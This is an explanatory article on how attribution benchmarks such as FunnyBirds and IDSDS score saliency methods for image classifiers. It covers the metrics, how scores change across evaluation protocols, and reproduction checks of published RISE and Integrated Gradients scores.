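# Reproducing attribution benchmark scores and comparing them across evaluation protocols

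## What an attribution benchmark measures

An attribution method gives each part of an input a number for its importance to a model's output. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels, and the numbers for one image make up an attribution map, or saliency map, which people mostly view as a heatmap over the image. Such a map can show that a network recognises cows partly by the grass they stand on. Different methods give different maps for the same prediction, so researchers have built benchmarks that score a method by comparing its maps with a target, a quantity they can measure on the model. A common target is how much the model's output falls when part of the image is removed.

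Scores for the same attribution method can differ widely from paper to paper. RISE, for example, is a method that hides random areas of an image and records how the output responds. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023), a benchmark of synthetic bird pictures, gives RISE a score of 0.73 on VGG16, a standard image classifier. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026), a preprint that proposes a new attribution technique, lists RISE at 0.302 on the same dataset. The lower score comes from a different evaluation. A bug in the later code seems unlikely, because RISE scored 0.726 on VGG16 when You ran it under the benchmark's own settings.

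### Why there is no answer key

Nobody knows the true importance of each pixel, as Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. If it were known, scoring an attribution map would be simple. The difficulty is that a map drastically simplifies the network's computation, and there is more than one defensible way to simplify it. Lack of data is not the problem, since a researcher can inspect the entire computation.

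Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. Its output rises from 0 to 1 when the inputs change from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3. Their method, Integrated Gradients, raises both inputs in proportion and gives all the credit for the rise to the input that ends at 1, because that input is the smaller one throughout. A method that averages over the orders in which the inputs could be raised splits the credit equally, because the output stays at 0 until both have been raised. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Setting one input at a time back to 0 lowers the output by 1 in each case, which agrees with the equal split. A benchmark based on this test would therefore give Integrated Gradients a lower score because it defines credit differently.

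In the FunnyBirds paper, Hesse and colleagues put "ground truth" in quotation marks and explain that their target assumes a hypothetical simpler model that processes each part of the bird separately, which the real network need not do. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024), a later paper on natural photographs, adds that there is no single correct answer to how simple the simpler model should be.

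Human judgement can't establish whether an attribution map is correct either. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, describe a network that labels a picture "car" partly because of the road. A map that highlights the road is right about that network, but it scores lower on any test that checks whether the highlights fall inside a box around the car. Formal definitions of faithfulness (how truly an explanation reflects the model) also conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares several and finds that they can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

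### The methods under test

Six methods come up repeatedly in this literature. Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM need access to the model's gradients. Occlusion, RISE and KernelSHAP only need to run the model on altered images.

Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that pixel changes slightly. Hesse and colleagues credit the method to *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016). It extends a practice from linear models, where people multiply each coefficient by its feature value. In a deep network it can fail when the output has levelled off, because the gradient is then close to zero even for a pixel that mattered a lot.

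Integrated Gradients addresses this by starting from a reference image, normally a black one, and turning it into the real picture in small steps. It accumulates the gradients along the way, including those from the steps where the output was still rising. The attributions add up to the difference in output between the real picture and the reference image.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on the network's last convolutional layer instead of on the pixels. It weights each of that layer's feature maps by the average gradient of the class score with respect to the map, adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values. For VGG16 the result has only 14 × 14 cells, so small objects tend to blur into their surroundings when the user enlarges it to the size of the image.

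Occlusion is the most direct of the six. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes covering one portion of the image after another with a grey square and watching the classifier's output. A region matters if covering it makes the output drop.

RISE makes many random masks, each of which dims many areas to black at once, and gives each pixel the average output over the masks that left it visible. Each mask begins as a small grid of on-off cells, which the method enlarges with soft edges and shifts at random. The user has to choose the number of masks, the size of the grid and the probability that a cell stays on.

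*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added to the ones already present, taken over every possible order of adding the features. To avoid going through every order, KernelSHAP switches subsets of features on and off and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving the most weight to subsets with nearly all or nearly none of the features switched on.

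### What goes into a score

A benchmark score depends on the attribution method, but also on the model, the images, the rule that turns pixels into part scores, the intervention operator, the metric and how the results are averaged.

The model being explained has a large effect on a method's score. With the rest of the FunnyBirds protocol unchanged, RISE scores 0.56 on ResNet-50 and 0.73 on VGG16, both convolutional networks, and 0.79 on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The ranking of methods also changes between networks. When Hesse and colleagues retrained the same architectures with another random seed, the score of Integrated Gradients changed by between 0.015 and 0.031. Matching a published score to two decimals therefore requires the original trained weights.

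The choice of images mattered about as much as the retraining. Hesse and colleagues checked six pairs of method and network, and using 2,500 test images instead of the 500 in FunnyBirds shifted this score by at most 0.032. Other evaluations keep only the images that the model classifies correctly.

A method's name does not specify all its settings. RISE's mask settings can vary, and so can the choice to keep an attribution's sign or take its absolute value. For Integrated Gradients, taking absolute values lowers the FunnyBirds score from 0.59 to 0.53 on ResNet-50 and raises it from 0.67 to 0.69 on VGG16.

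Attribution maps assign a number to each pixel, but many targets concern larger units, such as a beak or a square patch, so the benchmark needs a rule for combining pixel values into one value per unit. FunnyBirds sums the attribution inside each part's outline, which is widened slightly to include the edges. Gevaert and colleagues instead average the attribution over each segment. The two rules can rank parts differently. A large wing with low attribution throughout may have a higher sum than a small eye with high attribution, but a lower average. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single correct rule.

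The intervention operator is the rule for removing or replacing part of the input. It includes the fill value, which is what goes in the gap (black, grey, blur, noise). Every choice has side effects. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may report a balloon when an oval region is revealed on a plain canvas, and that blurring a small region often removes too little because a good classifier fills in the missing detail from the surroundings. The fill value can also affect rankings. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the fill value. FunnyBirds avoids part of the problem because its images are computer-rendered, so it can produce the same bird without its beak. The networks' training data also included birds with missing parts.

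The metric turns the comparison between map and target into a number. Some metrics remove pixels cumulatively, most important first, and measure how fast the output drops. Single deletion removes one part at a time and correlates the changes in output with the attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, draws on work by Tomsett and colleagues to argue that no single metric should be treated as authoritative, because the method that one metric ranks highest often ranks near the bottom on another.

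A single-deletion benchmark computes one correlation per image, then takes the mean over the images. Some papers report this mean for each network, while others also average over networks.

### A Spearman correlation by hand

Single deletion normally uses Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and ignores the sizes of the underlying numbers. It runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical order). Suppose a bird has five parts, and an attribution method and a deletion experiment give the following invented values.

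| Part | Attribution | Rank | Fall in output when removed | Rank | Rank difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wings | 0.36 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Beak | 0.31 | 2 | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tail | 0.15 | 3 | 0.3 | 5 | 4 |
| Feet | 0.10 | 4 | 0.9 | 4 | 0 |
| Eyes | 0.08 | 5 | 1.2 | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to S = 10. When there are no ties, the correlation for n parts is ρ = 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)). Here ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5.

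If the method had ranked the beak ahead of the wings, S would be 8 and ρ would be 0.6. With five untied parts, ρ is always a multiple of 0.1, so the score for a single image is coarse and only the mean over several hundred images is very informative. The sizes of the drops don't affect ρ, which would still be 0.5 if removing the beak had lowered the output by 40 instead of 4.0. Hesse and colleagues count this as an advantage in their 2024 paper, because a network doesn't score higher just by producing larger outputs, and scores can be compared between networks.

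FunnyBirds reports the mean ρ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, by adding 1 and halving, so a ρ of 0.5 becomes 0.75. A method that ranked the parts at random would average 0 on the raw scale and 0.5 on the rescaled one. The published 0.73 for RISE on VGG16 corresponds to a raw correlation of 0.46.

### Reproduction check and held-out transfer test

A benchmark's native protocol is the evaluation as its authors defined it, with their models, operator, metric and settings. For example, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) scores a new method under the native FunnyBirds protocol, using the three trained networks that come with the benchmark.

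A reproduction check runs a reimplemented method under the native protocol and compares the result with the published score to test whether the new code behaves like the old code. You's score of 0.726, against the published 0.73, is good evidence that the RISE implementation is sound, but no evidence that RISE produces good attributions. On ResNet-50 the published score is 0.56, which corresponds to a raw correlation of only 0.12, so code that matches it exactly still produces a ranking little better than chance.

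A held-out transfer test scores attributions against interventions that nobody used to compute them. It tests whether the ranking still predicts the model's behaviour when the image changes in a new way. In You's version, the bird parts are either inpainted from the surrounding pixels or covered with a patch of background texture. There is no published figure for the result to match. Whether a target is held out also depends on the attribution method. RISE dims areas to black and never removes a rendered beak, so strictly speaking even the native FunnyBirds target is held out for it. That target would not be held out for a method that removes the same parts in the same way as the benchmark.

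The two RISE scores from the beginning differ in nearly every component.

| Component | The score of 0.73 | The score of 0.302 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | VGG16 only | Mean over ResNet-50, VGG16 and ViT-B/16 |
| Images | 500 test images | 488 to 499 per network, all correctly classified |
| RISE setting | 6,000 masks | 512 masks |
| Intervention operator | Bird rendered without the part | Inpainting or background texture over the part |
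| Metric | Spearman, rescaled to 0–1 | Raw Spearman |

On the raw scale, the three published RISE scores are 0.12, 0.46 and 0.58, with a mean of 0.39. Using the same scale and the same three networks for both figures reduces the apparent gap from 0.43 to a little under 0.09. The remaining gap reflects the new operators, the smaller number of masks and the slightly different images. All three changed at once, so we cannot tell from these two scores how much each contributed.

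## How two single-deletion benchmarks produce a score

Removing part of the image is the difficult step in single deletion. A network trained only on whole photographs may react to a black square because the image looks unusual. The drop in output is then a poor measure of how much the covered region contributed to the output.

FunnyBirds and the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) both first train the network under test on images with pieces missing, so that such images are no longer unlike its training data. FunnyBirds uses computer-rendered birds. IDSDS, which Hesse and colleagues introduced in their 2024 paper, uses ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

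### The FunnyBirds dataset

Hesse and colleagues modelled 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings by hand. From the 2,592 possible combinations, they drew 50 at random as species, the classes that a network has to tell apart. All the birds share one neutral body, which stays in every picture so that removing a part never leaves another one floating. Random background objects, lighting and viewpoints make the task harder. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly, and the three standard networks get between 98% and 100%.

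Hesse and colleagues removed 0 to 5 randomly chosen parts from each image in half of the training set. If the six numbers are equally likely, about 42% of all training images should lack at least one part. *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026), which reuses the dataset to study species absent from a network's training data, reports 41%.

A bird without its beak may fit more than one species, so the training scheme accepts every species that has all the remaining parts, with equal weight. If two species differ only in the beak, a beakless bird counts half towards each. With all five parts gone, every species fits, and the designers checked that such images can't be classified better than by guessing, which rules out clues in the background.

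### From a bird to a score

Scoring one attribution map takes six pictures of the same bird, one complete and five that each lack one part. For each picture, the network produces a logit (the raw class score before conversion into a probability) for the bird's species. The beak's measured importance is how far this logit falls when the beak is removed. The renderer draws whatever lies behind the missing beak, so the test needs no fill value.

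The renderer also supplies an exact outline of each part. The benchmark uses a 5 × 5 pixel square to widen each outline by two pixels on every side, in a picture 256 pixels wide, and sums the attribution inside. Attribution outside the five widened outlines doesn't count, so a map could put most of its weight on a tree in the background and still get a perfect single-deletion score if it ranked the bird's parts correctly. FunnyBirds tests for this separately with distractibility, which penalises a map for marking parts or background objects whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5%.

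With five sums and five falls for each image, the benchmark computes Spearman's correlation ρₙ for image n and averages over all N images:

SD = 1/2 + (1/2N) Σ ρₙ

SD stands for single deletion. To get back to the raw scale, the formula is

mean ρ = 2 × SD − 1

The rescaling halves every gap between methods, which matters when comparing with a paper that reports raw correlations. It also means that a score printed to two decimals gives the raw correlation only to within 0.01. The raw correlations that You measured for RISE on this target (0.115, 0.452 and 0.576) agree with the converted published scores to that precision.

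Some of the variation in these scores is noise. If a method ranks five untied parts at random, the correlation for one image has a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean over 500 images has a standard error of about 0.022, or 0.011 after rescaling, so a single-deletion score of 0.51 or 0.52 is hard to distinguish from the chance level of 0.5.

The table gives the published SD scores, with the raw correlation in brackets.

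| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.56 (0.12) | 0.73 (0.46) | 0.79 (0.58) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.59 (0.18) | 0.67 (0.34) | 0.65 (0.30) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.55 (0.10) | 0.75 (0.50) | 0.70 (0.40) |
| Input×Gradient | 0.54 (0.08) | 0.55 (0.10) | 0.51 (0.02) |

A different method scores best on each network. On ResNet-50 the order means little, because the whole column spans 0.05, not much more than retraining the network can shift a score. On ViT-B/16, RISE leads Integrated Gradients by 0.14, which is much too large a gap for retraining to explain. Input×Gradient is indistinguishable from random ranking on that network.

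These scores are low compared with those on the benchmark's other tests, where values above 0.9 are common. One of those tests measures whether a map marks enough parts to identify the species. Hesse and colleagues call correctness, the property that SD measures, a weakness of every method they examined. They suggest that the methods may find the right areas but fail to order them, or that a heatmap may be too crude a summary of what the network does.

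Newer methods score about the same. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* lists six gradient-based methods under the same protocol. The best on ResNet-50 is IDGI, a variant of Integrated Gradients that weights contributions by the squared gradient, with 0.615. The best on VGG16 and ViT-B/16 is SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, with 0.709 and 0.780. The comparison leaves out Grad-CAM and RISE, whose 2023 scores of 0.75 and 0.79 on those two networks are higher.

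### How the rule for part scores changes the result

FunnyBirds also covers explanations that are not heatmaps. It does this with interface functions, which are rules that turn each type of explanation into a common form, such as one importance number for each bird part. For attribution maps, the interface function sums the attribution inside an outline.

Some explanations don't include part importances. LIME, as the benchmark uses it, only marks pixels as important or unimportant, so there is no ranking of parts to correlate. The published results still list an SD of 0 for LIME. A real 0 would mean that LIME had reversed the order of the parts in every image, so this 0 has to be treated as a missing value. The zeros are also included in LIME's overall score, which is about 0.3 even though its completeness is around 0.9.

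ProtoPNet classifies an image by finding regions that resemble prototypes, which are stored patches from the training images. These matches are its explanation. The FunnyBirds interface function draws a box around each matching region and fills it with a single value, the strength of the match times the prototype's weight for the class. It then adds the boxes together and sums the values inside each part. The published single-deletion (SD) score was 0.24, which Hesse and colleagues thought ProtoPNet's poor localisation could explain.

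Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, objected to using the boxes. ProtoPNet computes a similarity map for each prototype, with a value for every location, and the box only roughly outlines the map's peak. In one of their examples, a box covers nearly the whole bird and gives the eyes an importance of 333, where the similarity map gives 0. A box with a uniform value also favours large parts, since each part inside it receives a sum proportional to its area. They proposed weighting the similarity maps, adding them together and summing the values inside each part instead, which raised SD to 0.73.

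Most of that rise had another cause. Opłatek and colleagues had rewritten the experiment and trained their own models because the original code was not yet public. When it came out, they found an error in it and added a correction to the front of their paper. The scores with the released code are as follows.

| Rule and code | SD | Raw correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes, code as released | 0.24 | −0.52 |
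| Boxes, error fixed | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Similarity maps, error fixed | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The error accounts for 0.51 of the difference and the choice of rule for 0.08. Opłatek and colleagues maintain that their conclusions stand. The changes still go in the direction they reported, but some differ in size. They reported that the new rule lowered the score on the preservation check, which tests whether the parts marked as important are enough to keep the prediction, from 0.91 to 0.40. After the correction, the score falls only to 0.84.

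An effect of 0.08 is still larger than many gaps between methods in the first table, and it comes from a step that papers often describe in a single sentence. The code error was also visible in the results, because a mean correlation of −0.52 over 500 images is about 23 standard errors below chance. An uninformative explanation would have scored close to chance, so a result this far below it suggests that something systematically reversed or scrambled the ranking.

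### IDSDS on photographs

IDSDS uses photographs, which can't be re-rendered with a part such as a dog's ears removed. Hesse and colleagues therefore divide each image into 16 patches of equal size and delete one patch at a time by setting its pixels to zero after normalising the image. With the usual ImageNet normalisation, which subtracts the average colour, zero is mid-grey, not black, so a reimplementation that blacks out the patch before normalising would run a different test.

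The rest resembles FunnyBirds. The attribution inside each patch is summed to give 16 numbers, the falls in the logit give another 16, and the score is the mean Spearman correlation:

IDSDS = (1/N) Σ rₙ

There is no rescaling, so chance is 0. Because all patches have the same area, summing and averaging the attribution give the same ranking, whereas the choice can matter for bird parts. The drawback is that a patch may contain half an ear and some grass, and the score does not reflect how a map distributes its attribution within the patch.

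Before the test, each network needs fine-tuning (further training from its existing weights) for 30 epochs, or passes through the training images, with one random patch deleted in half of the images. This took about 7 hours for a ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues chose the proportions to match the test exactly. Whole images are 16 times as common during fine-tuning as images missing any one particular patch, and in the test the whole image is used in 16 comparisons and each deletion in one. FunnyBirds matches training to the test less closely. Its networks were trained on birds with anything from none to all of their parts missing, but the SD score only ever involves removing one.

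For each image, Hesse and colleagues deleted the patch whose removal hurt the network most. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 41.9% for the original ResNet-50 and from 76.9% to 54.0% for the fine-tuned one. Getting the network used to grey patches therefore removed roughly a third of the original drop, and that third was probably due to the unusual appearance of the images. Hesse and colleagues attribute the rest to the loss of important content.

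The score is measured on the fine-tuned network rather than the original one that somebody wanted to explain. Hesse and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the probability assigned to the correct class by 0.049 on average for ResNet-50 and by 0.028 for VGG16, compared with a difference of 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and the original VGG16. Grad-CAM maps differed by 0.047 for ResNet-50 before and after fine-tuning, and by 0.193 between the two architectures. They take this as strong evidence that the fine-tuned models still use very similar features. That seems fair, though the 0.049 shift is more than a third of the difference between the two architectures. For someone who needs to explain one specific deployed model, its IDSDS is therefore an approximation.

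### Why random masks leak no class information

Training on damaged images can give the network a new clue if the damage depends on what is in the picture. Suppose a researcher blacks out the pixels that an attribution method rates highest and retrains the network on the results. In a picture of a dog, the black region may have the outline of a dog, and the network can learn to recognise dogs by that shape. ROAR, a benchmark that Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, retrains on images of this kind. It also has to retrain separately for each attribution method, so it tests the methods on different networks.

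IDSDS picks the patch at random, without regard to the image or its class. Hesse and colleagues prove that nothing can leak by using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a class C and a mask M it is

I(C; M) = H(M) − H(M | C)

where H(M) is the uncertainty about the mask, in bits, and H(M | C) is the uncertainty that remains once the class is known. In IDSDS there is no deletion with probability 1/2, and each of the 16 patches goes with probability 1/32. That gives H(M) = 1/2 × 1 + 16 × 1/32 × 5 = 3 bits. Learning that the picture shows a dog does not change any of these probabilities, so H(M | C) is 3 bits as well and the mutual information is zero.

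IDSDS uses a plain grid for the same reason. Masks that followed object outlines would be more meaningful to a human reader, but their shapes would depend on the image's content and could reveal the class. IDSDS also uses one set of random masks for every attribution method, so it evaluates them all on the same fine-tuned network.

### Scores on ImageNet

The 2024 paper gives these scores for ResNet-50 and for two networks designed to be explainable. The last column converts them to the FunnyBirds scale.

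| Method or network | IDSDS | On the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, random-noise reference | 0.255 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 0.196 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.57 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.070 | 0.54 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 0.314 | 0.66 |
| BagNet-33 | 0.797 | 0.90 |

On a common scale, RISE scores 0.57 for ResNet-50 here and 0.56 in the FunnyBirds paper. Its raw score here, 0.131, is on a different scale, so it doesn't show that RISE performs worse on real photographs. Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient are also within 0.01 of their FunnyBirds scores, and only Grad-CAM is clearly higher. Some of this closeness may be coincidence, since ranking 16 patches is a different task from ranking five bird parts.

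Integrated Gradients with a reference image of random noise scores best among the model-agnostic methods, which work on standard networks without a special design. Hesse and colleagues found this surprising, because the version with a zero reference scores lower even though it uses the same fill value as the deletions. RISE, by contrast, drops to 0.065 when noise replaces its usual fill. Matching a method's fill value to the benchmark's evidently does not guarantee a better score.

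BagNet-33 scores far higher than everything else. It computes the evidence for each class separately in small windows of the image, 33 pixels on a side, and combines the results linearly. Its attribution map shows this evidence. Deleting a patch removes the evidence from the windows inside it and leaves distant windows unchanged, so the map comes close to predicting the deletion results by construction. Hesse and colleagues had already suggested this as the likely reason in the FunnyBirds paper, where BagNet got an SD of 0.76 and the highest overall score.

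The 0.797 figure therefore describes a network that is easier to explain, and does not mean that BagNet's maps would help anyone understand a ResNet-50. The fine-tuned BagNet-33 correctly classifies 68.4% of ImageNet images, compared with 76.9% for ResNet-50. Across all the networks in the study, those with higher IDSDS tended to have lower accuracy.

Hesse and colleagues also compared variants of the same architecture and found that deeper ResNets scored lower. Removing batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values, raised the score of every method they examined. Computing the attribution from the final probability instead of the logit lowered the score of almost every method, which matters when trying to match a published score.

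The ranking of methods on ResNet-50 changed little when the settings changed. The rank correlation was 0.93 between rankings with 4 and 16 patches, and 0.90 between rankings with 16 and 64. The scores changed more. With 64 patches most methods fell to between 0 and 0.06, so an IDSDS value means little unless the number of patches is given with it. Replacing the zero fill with random noise or a blurred image left the ranking almost unchanged (0.99 and 0.96). Fill values have had larger effects in other deletion tests. They probably had less effect here because the network was fine-tuned on each fill before the test, so none of them was unfamiliar. Five fine-tuning runs with different random seeds also gave nearly identical rankings.

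### Interactions between parts

Even with familiar inputs, a score built from removing one part at a time contains no information about how parts work together. For example, a hypothetical network might add 4 to the logit if it detects the right beak or the right tail, and nothing extra for both. The eyes, wings and feet add 1, 0.5 and 0.2.

| Part | Fall when removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
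| Beak | 0 | 2 |
| Tail | 0 | 2 |
| Eyes | 1 | 1 |
| Wings | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Feet | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Removing only the beak or only the tail changes nothing, because the other is still there. Single deletion therefore ranks the two most useful parts last. Shapley values, which average each part's contribution over every order of adding the parts, split the 4 points between the beak and tail and rank them first. When tied parts share their average rank, the correlation between the two columns is −0.58, which gives an SD of 0.21. An explanation that describes the network correctly in one reasonable sense would therefore score far below chance.

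FunnyBirds has nine tails for 50 species, so the tail alone narrows the choice to five or six species on average, and the tail and wings together allow 54 combinations. Often several different sets of parts are each enough to identify a bird. If a bird still fits only one species after losing a part, its training label stays the same, so training encourages the network to keep the same prediction. The falls for such parts may then be small, and their order may be partly accidental.

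Hesse and colleagues acknowledge the limitation in both papers. They argue that any explanation has to simplify, and that it makes little sense yet to test attribution methods on combinations because most give one number per feature. They are right about simplification. But a method can take combinations into account and still give one number per part, as Shapley values do, and single deletion penalises such a method whenever parts can substitute for one another.

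FunnyBirds partly makes up for this with other tests. Its deletion check simultaneously removes all the parts that an explanation marks as important and records whether the predicted species changes. An explanation that marked both the beak and the tail of the invented bird would probably pass. The check gives only a yes or no for each image and depends on a threshold for what counts as important, but it does detect redundancy, and the networks were trained on birds with several parts missing. IDSDS has no equivalent check. Its networks were fine-tuned on images with one missing patch but never two, so testing the 120 possible pairs of patches would again involve unfamiliar images unless the networks were also fine-tuned on pairs.

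## Checking a reimplemented method against its published score

A paper that proposes a new attribution method usually compares it with older ones, which requires running the older methods with new or adapted code. A bug in that code would probably lower the older methods' scores and make the new method look better than it is. A reproduction check is meant to catch such bugs.

### The procedure

The check starts from the trained network checkpoints released with the benchmark. Anyone who retrained the FunnyBirds networks instead would also have to train each one twice and keep the run with the higher test accuracy, as Hesse and colleagues did.

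It makes sense to confirm the network's accuracy before computing any attributions. One pass through the test images shows whether the weights have loaded properly and whether the new code resizes and normalises images as the original did. Hesse and colleagues also found that explanation scores tended to differ more between training runs whose accuracy differed more. If the accuracy doesn't match the original, there is little point in going on to the attribution score.

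The next step is to fix every setting of the attribution method. The paper may not list them all. The FunnyBirds paper, for example, doesn't give the mask settings for RISE, so anyone repeating the run has to look elsewhere, most likely in the released code.

Then the researcher runs the native metric, preferably with the benchmark's own scoring code, because a rewritten metric would be another possible cause of a mismatch. Released code can also be wrong, as the ProtoPNet error showed, so a matching score shows only that the new run agrees with the old one, which may be mistaken.

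The last step is to compare the two scores and decide whether they match, using a tolerance chosen before the run. Without one, it is tempting to call any gap small or to keep adjusting the settings until the gap closes. RISE has three settings for its masks alone, so someone who tried enough combinations could probably reach the published score with faulty code.

Two averages over thousands of images can also agree by accident, so comparing individual values, where they exist, is a much stricter test. You made one such comparison on ImageNet for the measured effects of deleting patches, which the preprint computes once for its own method and once for the evaluation target. The largest difference between the stored values was zero. This only checks the target, so the older methods' attributions need a separate check.

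### RISE on FunnyBirds

You reran RISE on FunnyBirds with the released checkpoints and the native part removals, using 6,000 masks, an 8 × 8 grid and a probability of 0.1 that a grid cell stays on. On average, each mask hides about nine tenths of the picture, and any given spot is visible in about 600 masks.

| Network | Published SD | Rerun | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.558 | 0.002 |
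| VGG16 | 0.73 | 0.726 | 0.004 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.79 | 0.788 | 0.002 |

The paper concludes that the rerun reproduces the published scores to within 0.005. But the published scores have only two decimals, so the third decimal of each difference means very little. A printed 0.73 could be anything from 0.725 to 0.735, and the true gap on VGG16 could be anywhere between 0 and 0.009. The table does show that all three new scores round to the published ones. Closer agreement can't be established without the original unrounded values.

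You describes the rerun as using the official setting, which suggests that it covered all 500 images, but doesn't say so outright. You's main comparison keeps only the correctly classified images, which number 499 for ResNet-50, 497 for VGG16 and 488 for ViT-B/16. If the rerun did the same, the missing images would hardly affect the scores for ResNet-50 and VGG16, but could slightly affect the score for ViT-B/16. If RISE ranked the parts in the 12 images missing for ViT-B/16 no better than chance, including them would lower 0.788 to 0.781, which rounds to 0.78.

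You can also use the image counts to check the networks. As fractions of 500 they are 0.998, 0.994 and 0.976, which round to the accuracies in the FunnyBirds paper (1.00, 0.99 and 0.98), as we would expect if you loaded the right weights.

### Choosing the tolerance

Hesse and colleagues measured how much SD changed when they retrained the networks or enlarged the test set. Those changes are a rough guide for judging the size of a gap between a reimplemented method's score and its published one, but they give no such figures for RISE.

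| Method and network | Change after retraining | Change with 2,500 images |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, ResNet-50 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Integrated Gradients, VGG16 | 0.015 | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients, ViT-B/16 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Input×Gradient, ResNet-50 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Input×Gradient, VGG16 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| Input×Gradient, ViT-B/16 | 0.017 | 0.004 |

The gaps in You's rerun are smaller than most of these changes. This is less impressive given that You used the original networks and, as far as we can tell, the original images, so neither added variation.

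A tolerance of 0.03 would be too loose for this rerun. On ResNet-50, the published scores of Integrated Gradients (0.59), Grad-CAM (0.55) and Input×Gradient (0.54) all lie within 0.03 of RISE's 0.56, so code that computed one of those methods instead of RISE could pass. The sampling error of about 0.011 from using 500 images doesn't belong in the tolerance, because both runs score the same images and share that error.

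Rounding can account for a difference of up to 0.005. A rerun of RISE can differ further because it draws new random masks, and perhaps because of small numerical differences between software versions. We don't know how large these effects are because the published results include only one score per network, but repeating the run with several sets of masks would show this. A researcher who retrained the networks would need a wider tolerance, about 0.03 for SD.

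Matching RISE's published score to two decimals is stronger evidence on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scores only 0.01 lower, so a match hardly distinguishes the two methods. On ViT-B/16, the closest published score is 0.03 lower and belongs to Rollout, a method for vision transformers that combines the network's attention weights. Of the methods that Hesse and colleagues ran on all three networks and gave an SD score, only RISE scores higher on ViT-B/16 than on the other two networks, and You's rerun has the same pattern. Together, the three matches make a serious bug in the RISE code unlikely.

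### Integrated Gradients on ImageNet

A second check, on ImageNet, used IDSDS to score two versions of Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50. The version with a zero reference image scored 0.194, against 0.196 in the 2024 paper by Hesse and colleagues. The version with a random-noise reference image scored 0.252, against 0.255 in the same paper.

These scores don't cover the same images. Hesse and colleagues calculated IDSDS on all 50,000 images in the ImageNet evaluation split. According to You, the check used the original full-scale setting, but both scores also appear, to one more decimal place, in a table of results for correctly classified images only. The fine-tuned ResNet-50 classifies 76.92% of the images correctly, so the rerun leaves out about 11,500 images that count towards the published score.

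We can work out what the missing images would have to look like for the code to agree perfectly with the original. If x is the mean correlation on the misclassified images, then for the zero reference

0.7692 × 0.1941 + 0.2308 × x = 0.196

This gives x ≈ 0.20, and the same calculation for the noise reference gives 0.26. Both values are only about 0.01 above the means for correctly classified images. A difference that small is plausible, so the filter could account for the whole gap.

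The number of steps could also account for the difference of 0.002. You's experiments used 32 steps, and Hesse and colleagues don't state how many they used. In You's ImageNet results, averaged over three networks, going from 16 steps to 32 raises the score from 0.238 to 0.242, so a different step count might produce a difference of about 0.002. The filter and the step count could also have larger effects that partly cancel out.

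The table of correctly classified images also helps to identify the networks used in You's experiments. IDSDS requires fine-tuned networks, but it is easy to load the ordinary ones by mistake. Based on the accuracies that Hesse and colleagues give for ResNet-50, VGG16 and ViT-B/16, the total number of correct classifications should be about 115,865 with the fine-tuned networks and about 114,570 with the ordinary ones. You's total is 115,876. A difference of 11 in 150,000 from the fine-tuned total strongly suggests that these are the same fine-tuned networks.

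Integrated Gradients is not very sensitive to loading the wrong weights. Hesse and colleagues also ran the single-deletion test on the ordinary ResNet-50, where the two versions of Integrated Gradients scored 0.208 and 0.261. Someone who loaded the wrong weights and allowed a tolerance of 0.02 would have declared a match. Grad-CAM would have been a better check, since it scores 0.236 on the fine-tuned network and 0.342 on the ordinary one.

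### What the two checks cover

The RISE check used 6,000 masks, but You's main comparison table uses 512. The two runs presumably share the same code, so the match is still good evidence against a bug, though it gives little information about how well RISE performs with 512 masks.

RISE averages over random masks, so its random error shrinks with the square root of the number of masks. If the other settings stay the same, the error with 512 masks is √(6000/512) ≈ 3.4 times as large as with 6,000. Random error in an attribution map tends to change the ranking of the parts and pull the correlation towards zero. The 512-mask version may therefore understate RISE's performance, which would favour the new method.

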